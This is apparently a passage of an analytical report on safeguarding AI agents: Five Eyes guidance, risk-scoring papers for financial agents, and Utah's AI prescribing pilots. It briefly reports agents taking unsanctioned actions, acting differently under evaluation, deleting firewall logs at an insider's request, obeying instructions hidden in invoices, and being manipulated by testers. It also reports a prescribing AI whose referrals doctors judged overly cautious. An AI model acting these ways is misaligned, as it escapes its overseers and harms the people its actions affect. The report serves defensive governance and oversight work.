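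The last reason is **unclear accountability**. If several agents jointly approve a payment, each makes only part of the decision, and the records may be scattered across several logs. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an error, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. This would be a serious problem for a worker who wants to know why an agent cut their pay. The agencies recommend that organisations decide in advance who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added that organisations should name who is responsible for an agent's operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

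These reasons are mostly about how likely an agent is to fail, whereas limiting it to low-risk tasks reduces the harm a failure can do. The limit makes sense if nobody can estimate that likelihood well, because it reduces the damage however often the agent fails.

### The recommended safeguards

The agencies recommend dozens of practices, several of which are also in Singapore's framework. The most relevant for consequential agents are:

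- **Least privilege.** The agent keeps its access for as short a time as possible, and the system checks its permission at every request. The agent can't change its own privileges.
- **A separate identity for each agent.** Every agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and other systems refuse any agent that isn't in it. This stops impostors, but it would not have exposed the attacker in the procurement example, who worked through the real agent.
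- **Fail-safe defaults.** When the agent is uncertain, it stops and refers the matter to a person.
- **Rollback.** The organisation keeps earlier versions so that it can return the agent to a state in which it behaved well. This repairs the agent but doesn't bring back a payment, so the agencies also advise making the agent's actions reversible.
- **Logs the agent cannot alter.** The agent has no write access to the logs, and a person must approve any request to delete them. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.
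- **Staged deployment.** The agent starts with little access and autonomy, and gets more over time.
- **Stricter approval for higher stakes.** Several agents must agree on an action with moderate stakes. An action with high stakes also needs a person's approval. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent itself.

Agreement among agents may offer less protection than it seems to. Three agents built on the same model could all misread an invoice in the same way or obey a malicious instruction hidden in it. The agencies also describe linked failures in which agents accept one another's false results.

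Staged deployment protects people only if the deployer evaluates the agent before each expansion and is willing to go back to an earlier stage. The agencies recommend both, and suggest starting in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't affect real systems. The clinic in the first section also expanded its assistant's job in stages, but it may not have checked anything in between.

The NCSC gave a more concrete example in its interim advice of August 2026. An organisation might first run its agent during office hours, when staff can watch it, and allow it to work at night or on weekends only after the controls have proved effective. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions prompted the advice.

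### Why give approval rules for work that agents shouldn't do?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also give rules on approving high-stakes actions, which organisations that follow this advice would seem not to need. The agencies never explain why they give both. The two can be reconciled in at least three ways.

On a strict reading, the limit excludes all high-stakes work, and the approval rules cover dangerous steps that arise within low-risk tasks. For example, an agent that tidies old files might try to delete critical records, which is one of the actions for which the agencies want human approval. This reading takes the word "only" literally, but it doesn't explain why the agencies recommend an elaborate procedure, with several agents and a person, for actions that an organisation could simply block.

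Other readers treat the limit as a starting point. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) restates the limit, then describes an approach in which an organisation expands an agent's autonomy only as its security controls mature. The news site TechInformed also took the advice to mean starting with low-risk tasks. On this reading, the approval rules are for later stages. The conclusion of the agencies' guidance supports this reading, because it advises deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks".

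The limit could also apply only to what agents do alone. The agencies tell organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions "without prior human approval", which suggests that an agent may take them with approval. A later change to Australia's government security manual supports this reading. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that AI applications require human approval before "sensitive or high-impact actions", whereas the previous version recommended it for actions that the organisation itself had defined as risky. An approval rule would have little purpose for actions that no AI should ever take. Still, the manual covers AI applications in general, so it doesn't settle what the six agencies meant in May.

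The choice matters a great deal to the clinic:

| Reading | May the assistant change a dose now? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | No, even if a doctor approves | New advice from the agencies |
| Starting point | No | Good results at earlier stages, and better controls |
| Limit on acting alone | Yes, if a doctor approves each change | For changes without a doctor, new advice |

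The starting-point reading fits the most passages. It explains the advice on staged deployment, which would have little purpose if agents could never move beyond low-risk work. It also fits the NCSC's August advice to match controls to the agent's autonomy and risk, and to have human oversight in higher-risk uses. The third reading is the most convenient for companies, but it makes safety depend heavily on whether the doctor really checks each dose.

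Another, more practical explanation may be that organisations that already use agents for more than low-risk tasks need more advice than an instruction to stop. The agencies observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### What evidence would justify lifting the limit

The agencies advise assuming, "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", that agents may behave unexpectedly. They don't attach this condition to the limit on tasks, though the two pieces of advice clearly belong together. They set no date or measurable test, and don't name anyone to decide when the condition is met.

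Better tests would be one kind of evidence. The agencies say the results of current security tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. Researchers could check a test by comparing many agents' failure rates in it with their failure rates in supervised use. If the test predicted real failures well, an organisation would have some reason to trust it for the next agent.

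A long record without serious errors would also help. If an agent handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, its true error rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. So 3,000 correct payments support a rate below 1 in 1,000, but a company that makes 10,000 payments a month could still make up to ten wrong ones every month. Showing that an assistant orders a dangerous dose less than once in 100,000 prescriptions would take about 300,000 prescriptions without such an error. The cases must also resemble the agent's future work, so a good record in booking appointments is very weak evidence of safe prescribing. The organisation may have to start counting again when it adopts a new model.

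Even a long record is weak evidence that an agent will withstand attackers, because they look for the unusual request that makes it fail. It is better to assume that an attacker has taken control and measure the most damage they could do. In the procurement example, testers could take over the minor tool and see how much money they can move before someone stops them. If strict payment limits keep the loss to €500 in repeated tests by outsiders, the organisation has a decent argument for letting the agent make small payments, even if it can't predict the model's behaviour. This fits a rule from an NCSC blog post, reprinted by New Business, that an agent isn't ready if the organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

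Containment works less well in medicine, because a dose can be within every permitted limit and still be wrong for the patient. Security tests can't detect such an error, so the clinic would also need medical evidence, ideally from comparing the agent with doctors doing the same work.

The agencies put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. That is sensible for a power grid, but slow decisions on disability benefits also hurt people, and human clerks also approve false invoices and misread payslips. If an agent with good safeguards caused clearly less harm than the current process, including in rare but severe cases, excluding it would be hard to justify.

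No such general case exists yet. The NCSC said in August that the evidence was still developing and that formal guidance would follow. In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. These help organisations prepare for failures, but they aren't evidence that failures have become rare.

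Regulators could lift the limit for one kind of task at a time and set the required number of supervised cases in advance, much as Utah has done for AI prescribing. Otherwise, an organisation that has already paid for an agent will decide whether the evidence is good enough.

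## Scoring the risk of financial agents

The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks but didn't explain how to recognise one. Banks have long calculated the risk of loans and trades, and two papers from 2026 try to do something similar for AI agents. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, combine four ratings into a score, and a high score makes certain controls mandatory. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that for some harms no amount of monitoring or repair is enough. (Both work for the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity.)

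### Four ratings and a threshold

Aldridge and Krawciw rate a system from 1 to 3 on four properties:

- **Autonomy (A):** how far it acts without a person.
- **Reversibility (R):** whether someone can undo the harm.
- **Blast radius (B):** how far the harm spreads, for example to one customer, the whole firm or the market.
- **Policy mutability (M):** how often its way of making decisions changes, for instance through retraining.

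The score is a weighted average:

score = w_A × A + w_R × R + w_B × B + w_M × M

Each institution chooses its own weights, which must add up to 1, so the score lies between 1 and 3. If the score is 2.5 or higher, the institution must monitor the system for drift from its originally tested behaviour, use other agents to check compliance, and install a kill switch. Aldridge and Krawciw call the threshold provisional and describe the score as a triage tool rather than a validated measure of risk.

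A trading agent that keeps learning while it trades is rated 3 for autonomy, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for mutability. With equal weights of 0.25, its total score is between (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.5 and (3 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.75, so the controls are mandatory either way.

The formula only works if a higher number means more risk on every scale, and the reversibility ratings don't follow this rule consistently. Aldridge and Krawciw give a 1 to an agent that blocks suspected fraud, because the harm of refusing an honest payment "cannot be undone". But they rate a hedge fund whose reversibility was "impaired" at 2 to 3. If 1 means irreversible, making a harm permanent lowers the risk score, so the scale has to run the other way, with 3 for irreversible harm.

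| System | A | R as published | B | M | Equal-weight average | Average if irreversible harm gets R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent that keeps learning | 3 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5–2.75 | Unchanged |
| Agent that blocks suspected fraud | 3 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2.0–2.5 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Hedge fund run by people | 1 | 2–3 | 3 | 1 | 1.75–2.0 | Unchanged |

The correction matters for the fraud agent, which always reaches the threshold on the corrected scale but reaches it only at the very top of its range with the published rating.

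### A pension payment that scores 2.0

Suppose a pension provider has an agent that prepares the monthly payment file for 40,000 pensioners. A clerk approves the file before it goes to the bank, and the provider rarely changes the model, so autonomy and mutability are both 1. If the agent mixes up the account numbers, strangers receive the money and may spend it, and 40,000 households miss their income on the same day. Reversibility and blast radius are therefore both 3 on the corrected scale. The average is (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.0, so none of the controls is mandatory.

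Changing the weights would raise this agent's score to 2.5 only if reversibility and blast radius together carried at least three quarters of the weight, because the score equals 1 + 2 × (w_R + w_B). With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on one factor must score 3 on all the others to reach 2.5.

The clerk's approval of the file lowers the agent's score, but one safeguard shouldn't cancel the need for the others, especially when nobody has checked that it works. Without the clerk, the agent would score 3, 3, 3 and 1, which averages exactly 2.5, and the provider would have to monitor it and have a kill switch. Adding the clerk removes both duties, even if the clerk never compares the 40,000 account numbers with last month's.

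The hedge fund in the table, Situational Awareness, is a real case with the same pattern. It borrowed heavily to bet on AI infrastructure, and people made all its decisions. According to press reports that Aldridge and Krawciw cite, its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. They point out that a score based only on autonomy and mutability would have made the fund look safer than it was. However, the full score with equal weights also leaves it below the threshold.

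### Repairing the average

The simplest fix is a rule that one extreme rating is enough to raise an agent's risk tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* partly does this. It averages its twelve ratings but also uses the highest one to help set the final tier. A rule of this kind is essential with that many ratings, because a single 3 among eleven 1s gives an average of only 1.17.

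The drawback is that too many systems may end up in the strict tier. Four ratings from 1 to 3 allow 81 combinations. Only 15 of them average 2.5 or more with equal weights, but 65 contain at least one 3. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has a comparable rule for individual actions, which it sorts into five classes by how recoverable they are. By default, the agent must ask a person before any action in the three least recoverable classes. This is sensible for deleting a database but unworkable if it covers every outgoing email, and the same goes for Singapore's examples of actions that need approval.

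A narrower rule would require the controls whenever reversibility and blast radius are both 3. This adds only three combinations, including the pension agent's, to the original 15. However, it would miss an agent that empties one pensioner's account, because the damage doesn't spread. None of the four ratings measures how badly an error hurts the person it affects. For a consequential agent, a better trigger is harm that is both irreversible and severe for the worst-affected person.

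Aldridge and Krawciw deal with harm to customers separately, through the costs that a fraud agent tries to minimise. If a missed fraud costs c_F and a wrongly refused payment costs c_P, the agent refuses a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds c_P / (c_P + c_F). In their example the costs are 1 and 0.1, so the agent refuses any payment with more than about a 9% chance of being fraudulent, including some that are 90% likely to be honest. If the bank valued the customer's trouble at 0.5, the cut-off would rise to 33%. Banks see fraud losses on their accounts but rarely estimate the customer's losses carefully, so Aldridge and Krawciw want an independent team to approve both costs before the agent goes live. This is a good proposal because it makes somebody write down how much a customer's loss counts.

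Another repair is to keep the average but also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a weighted average from 0 to 100 and a variance. A low average with a high variance calls for "targeted review of outliers". Converted to this scale, the pension agent would score 50 with the highest possible variance, which is a clear warning. But the paper's sample thresholds use only the average, and any action that scores below 30 is approved automatically. An action with one maximum rating and three minimum ratings would score 25 and be approved. The approval rule therefore has to include the variance, because a later review can't stop a payment that has already been made.

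Somebody has to supply the ratings, whichever formula an institution uses. *Recursive Governance* (2026), another scoring scheme for finance, has the head of the business line rate the possible harm from 1 to 10 and requires the chief risk officer to countersign. The countersignature is useful because the business line wants to use the agent and so has a reason to rate the harm low.

### How risk grows between checks

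Nagaraj and Lee multiply where Aldridge and Krawciw add. They start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank would lose, times the amount owed. Their version for agents is:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The severity of an error depends on how much of the harm the institution can repair, which is none if the harm is irreversible. If the harm is reversible, and the institution detects the error in time with probability 0.9 and can then repair it with probability 0.8, it recovers 72% of the harm on average.

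The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step is harmful with probability h, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.1% and T = 200, this is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. After 20 steps it is only 2%, but after 1,000 it is 63%. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps. It actually grows slightly slower, since doubling 200 steps to 400 gives 33% rather than 36%.)

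More frequent checks help because a person finds errors sooner, while it may still be possible to reverse them. If the agent has already sent money to a stranger, though, finding out after 20 steps may be no better than after 200. More frequent checks also don't by themselves reduce the number of errors. With a check every 20 steps, each stretch has a 2% chance of containing a harmful action, but the chance over all ten stretches is still 18%.

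Errors are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may repeat the same mistake all day. Suppose this happens in one run out of 100, and the agent errs in 10% of its steps in those runs and never errs in the others. The average error rate per step is still 0.1%, and the expected number of harmful actions in 200 steps is still 0.2. But the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1%, compared with 18% if errors were independent, and a bad run contains about 20 of them. Assuming independence would therefore overstate how often the pension provider has a problem and badly understate how large the problem is.

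Attacks can raise the error rate, hinder repair and widen the damage all at once, so multiplying the average of each factor can underestimate the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer service agent under attack in 3% of its sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved attacks.

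Agents can also fail together. In the same simulation, the reserve needed to cover bad outcomes at the 99% level was $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, but $782 if they all shared one underlying model. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact dollar amounts mean little, but the increase from sharing a model is convincing. A bank with hundreds of agents built on one company's model shouldn't count them as hundreds of separate risks.

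### A theorem about prevention

A score of 2.5 makes controls mandatory, but most of them detect trouble only after it has begun. Aldridge and Krawciw tested their monitor on artificial data in which a trading system's behaviour changed abruptly. A monitor that could re-run the system's decisions detected the change after 7 periods, while one that could only observe costs and decisions took 55. An institution can correct some of the errors made before detection, but others are irreversible.

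Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem. They distinguish review, which catches harmful actions, and reversibility, which limits their effects, from preventive controls such as withholding a permission. They assume that:

- The total harm is the sum of recoverable and irreversible harm.
- With enough review and reversibility, recoverable harm shrinks towards zero.
- Neither has any effect on a certain class of irreversible catastrophes, each of which costs at least θ. Only prevention does.
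- The institution sets a limit B on its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in its worst cases. It must stay within the limit under every attack scenario on a finite list.

If the institution looks at the worst 1% of sessions, its level τ is 0.99. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe per session under the worst scenario. Without prevention, expected shortfall can't be lower than:

θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

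If this exceeds B, no amount of review or reversibility is enough, and the institution has to prevent at least some of the catastrophic actions.

In the example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.594% of sessions, and the institution's limit is $2,500. Catastrophes therefore make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least 0.594 × $50,000, or about $29,700, nearly twelve times the limit. In the simulation, where catastrophes usually cost more than the minimum, the average was about $148,000. The cheapest acceptable combination of controls made about 99% of the catastrophic class impossible.

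The theorem applies only to harms that are irreversible, larger than the limit and frequent enough. With these figures, the minimum exceeds $2,500 only if a $50,000 catastrophe happens more often than once in 2,000 sessions. A bank with a million sessions a year could have nearly 500 such catastrophes without the minimum exceeding $2,500. An institution that can't accept even one needs a stricter test than expected shortfall.

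### How well the argument holds up

The result depends mostly on the assumption that review can't stop a catastrophe. This is true of a reviewer who reads the log the next morning, but a clerk who must approve a payment in advance can refuse it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks a catastrophe with probability q, the minimum shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value. In their example, review would have to block about 92% of catastrophes to bring $29,700 within the limit, and more than 98% for $148,000.

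In the paper's simulation, reviewers block 90% of the catastrophic actions they examine, but they can't examine everything when many alarms come at once. Review alone still leaves about 66 catastrophes per 100,000 sessions, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. The claim that only prevention works therefore follows from an assumption about who can intervene and when. The weaker claim that imperfect review leaves too many catastrophes at large volumes doesn't need that assumption and is more useful.

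*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand, which is milder than preventing the action outright. For the pension file, this could mean that a second clerk compares every account number with the previous month's and phones the pensioners whose details have changed. This is slow, but the provider can't prohibit the action because someone has to pay the pensions.

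Another option is to make fewer actions irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to delete or overwrite, so that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". It acknowledges that this can't guarantee a way to undo emails or actions in other companies' systems, which is where payments end up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some way of rolling back an agent's effects in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Banks have a simple method, which is to hold a large payment for a day before releasing it. The payment is reversible during that day, so late detection can still work.

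A ceiling on amounts is a partial form of prevention. Aldridge and Krawciw want one for each action of a customer-facing agent and another for its total over a period, because many small payments can add up to a large sum. If the agent in Nagaraj and Lee's example could lose no more than $2,000 per session, those losses would stay within the $2,500 limit however often it failed. But the ceiling would not protect a customer who needed that $2,000 for rent. The limit B describes what the institution can bear, which may be far more than its customers can.

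Prevention also moves some of the risk elsewhere. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate process that has its own authorisation and doesn't use an agent. But the people who run that process make mistakes too, and the theorem doesn't compare their errors with the agent's. An institution can't simply insert its own numbers, because catastrophes are rare and attackers adapt, and Nagaraj and Lee call this estimation problem unsolved. Their argument for prevention is most persuasive for powers the agent doesn't need, such as changing where a pension is paid when the agent's job is only to calculate the amount.

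### Four tiers by consequence alone

The four tiers that Syed and colleagues propose need neither averages nor probabilities, because each is defined by a consequence:

| Tier | Consequence of failure | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare |
| High | Significant but recoverable harm | Financial account management |
| Moderate | Limited harm | Research assistance |
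| Low | Errors are easy to verify | Drafts that a person reviews |

By these definitions the pension agent is critical because its errors may be irreversible, and the clerk's involvement doesn't change that. This avoids the main fault of the weighted score, which lets a low rating for autonomy cancel out the harm. The provider also can't leave the tier by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

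The examples fit the definitions less well. Financial account management is in the second tier, which implies that mistakes can be reversed, but a bank can't always recover money that an agent has sent to the wrong person. A provider that followed the example would choose weaker safeguards than one that followed the definition. The bottom tier is also defined by how easily people can check the work, while the others are defined by what happens if they don't.

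Consequences alone are also too coarse a basis for choosing every safeguard. They don't distinguish a payment agent with a fixed procedure from one that retrains itself every night, although the second needs much more frequent testing. Dayos's tiers for IT tickets also account for whether a person can realistically review each step, but not for retraining. A pension provider could combine the approaches by choosing compulsory safeguards according to the worst harm to any one pensioner, and using autonomy and mutability to decide how often to test them. Adding a clerk might then justify fewer tests, but the provider would still need the monitor and the kill switch.

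## AI prescribing in Utah

A reliable risk score requires a reliable estimate of how often an agent fails, which few institutions have. Utah is gathering evidence for such estimates in medicine by letting two companies' AI prescribe for real patients. Checks by doctors loosen as the number of patients grows. Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions, since January 2026. Nolla Health's AI has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026.

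Both companies would ordinarily need a licence to practise medicine. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which agrees not to act against a company that keeps to its agreement. Neither agreement is a state endorsement.

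### How Doctronic's AI renews a prescription

Suppose the bus driver with high blood pressure lives in Utah and has run out of lisinopril, a common drug for the condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the procedure:

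1. The driver proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, a doctor decides.

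The driver pays $4, or gets a free video visit with a doctor if the AI finds the prescription ineligible, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

At first the AI can't send anything by itself. A doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% each month. The agreement names the results Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no score that the company must reach before moving on. (The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes the first phase as 250 renewals in each drug class. That would be a stricter test, but the signed text counts 250 patients in total.)

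Patients can still sue Doctronic if its AI harms them, but the licensing division won't discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it removes one of the usual reasons for a prescriber to be careful.

### How Nolla's AI prescribes for acne

Nolla's patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI then chooses from preapproved treatments, all creams or other skin products. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

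*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, they review prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also describes weekly sampling in the last stage, after a stage of daily reviews. But according to Nolla, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. Every case is then reviewed at least weekly, and in the last stage a 10% sample is reviewed each month. If the sample is monthly, a wrong prescription could go unnoticed for several weeks, though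 Nolla says a doctor will also review every case that involves a side effect.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before late December 2026. These conditions are better than Doctronic's unspecified benchmarks because everyone can tell in advance what would count as failing.

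The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also stops Nolla from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The main safeguards in the two pilots are:

| Safeguard | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | 192 listed drugs | Preapproved skin treatments |
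| Exclusions | New drugs, changed doses, controlled substances | Oral drugs, severe acne, patients under 18 |
| Referral to a doctor | Complex or conflicting cases, or if the patient or pharmacist asks | Other kinds of drug, or poor results; patients can message a doctor at any time |
| Reporting | Monthly, with complaints, harms and agreement rates; a final report at the end | Monthly, with patient numbers and outcomes |
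| Liability | Company remains liable | Company remains liable and can't disclaim it |
| Power to stop | The state can end the pilot at any time, for any reason | Each new stage needs the state's written approval |

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

The 3/*n* rule for an agent's error-free payments applies to patients too. The chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* that makes this chance only 5%:

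(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 errors among 10,000 patients.

| Patients without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 |
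|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% | 88% |

A few hundred patients are enough to expose an AI that often chooses the wrong cream, but would probably not reveal a severe reaction that occurs in one patient out of 10,000. To lower the upper bound on the rate of serious errors to one in 10,000, Nolla would need 30,000 patients without a serious error. If doctors checked only 10% of prescriptions, Nolla would need 300,000 prescriptions for them to check 30,000.

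Even these bounds are optimistic because they assume no errors, whereas Nolla's target allows doctors to disagree with five prescriptions in 100. If doctors disagreed with five in 100, the true disagreement rate could be about 10%.

Doctors can block a bad prescription for any of the first 100 patients before it does harm, so a record without adverse events in that group reflects the AI and its doctors together more than the AI alone. Only the next 400 patients receive prescriptions that no doctor has approved. If none of those 400 has an adverse event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the adverse event rate is about 0.75% (3/400). Errors may also cluster in an uncommon skin condition that none of the first 500 patients has.

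### Why the drug list matters more for rare harms

Isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if a patient takes it during pregnancy. Suppose an AI that could prescribe it overlooked a pregnancy in one patient out of 10,000. A trial with 500 patients would have a 95% chance of missing the problem, and reviewing the prescription a week later might be too late. Because Nolla's AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, it can't cause this harm however often it overlooks a pregnancy. This limit is a preventive control, the kind of safeguard Nagaraj and Lee recommend for irreversible harms in finance.

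Doctronic's list is much less protective. It includes vitamins and allergy pills, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, and glipizide, which can lower blood sugar too far. Renewing an unchanged dose is safer than starting a drug, since the patient has already tolerated it. But a dose that was right last year may be too high if the patient's kidneys have since weakened. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises an article that warns about drugs that need frequent dose adjustments and patients whose condition can change quickly.

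There are also few supervised cases for each drug on the list. If each patient renews one drug, the first 250 patients provide an average of about 1.3 cases per drug, and the first 1,250 about 6.5. Most patients will probably need the common drugs, so Doctronic could finish both phases with hardly any evidence on the rarer and more dangerous ones. It would make more sense to count supervised cases separately for each group of drugs with similar risks.

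Both companies hope to widen what their AI may prescribe. Doctronic excluded all injectable drugs for safety, but its co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add some later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its founders told Fortune (2026) that they also hope to offer new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is exploring birth control and that its chief medical advisor would like to treat patients from the age of 13. A clean safety record with creams would be poor evidence that these expansions are safe, because birth control pills, for instance, can cause blood clots, a much more serious harm than irritated skin.

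### Results and security tests so far

In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, according to state figures reported by Fierce Healthcare. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the others, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of these cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody reviewed the 91% again. Neither doctor would have approved the remaining three or so renewals in 100 on the information the AI had gathered. In the later phases, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

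Doctors also judged 31% of the AI's referrals "overly cautious". Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save time, but Doctronic might then have to restart its count of supervised cases, as it would with a new model.

The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. That study covered a different task, so the drop to 91% shows that a good score in one setting is weak evidence of performance in another, not that the AI got worse. The same caution applies to Nolla's pre-launch figure of more than 96% agreement, which is only just above the 95% Nolla needs to advance.

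About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When doctors disagreed with the AI, the reported risk to the patient was at most "minor-to-moderate". But outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

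A typical user has little reason to deceive the AI, but critics quoted in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) fear that patients with an addiction might. Excluding controlled substances removes most of the incentive, but Doctronic's list includes a headache medicine with butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. This medicine would be easy to remove, and an early pilot does not seem to need it.

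### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials refused the next day, News From The States reported, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. These safeguards address the concern about patients in the first phase, but not the concern about later phases. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

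The main medical objection is that a patient who requests a renewal may be getting worse or have a complication, and the American College of Physicians argues that the request can be a chance to notice this. It adds that the rate at which doctors agree with the AI doesn't, on its own, establish that the AI is safe to use independently. If a doctor reviews only the information the AI collected, both can miss a symptom the AI never asked about, and the case will still count as agreement.

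Pharmacists have a more concrete version of this objection. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. This could matter a great deal for the bus driver, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and answer every question reassuringly. Requiring a recent reading from a pharmacy or home monitor would be an inexpensive improvement.

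Doctronic responds that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar comparison in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In considering whether the AI should need access to patients' existing health records, it weighed the advantages of access against the information doctors across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI makes care worse, but a bad habit among doctors is a weak reason to build it into software that might serve tens of thousands of people.

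Advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) opposes any staged loosening of review because human review becomes occasional rather than continuous. However, doctors who must approve every renewal indefinitely may stop reading carefully if they nearly always agree. Staged review is defensible if it can also become stricter again. Doctronic's agreement lets the state demand a plan to fix problems or end the pilot, but it contains no automatic rule for returning to an earlier stage.

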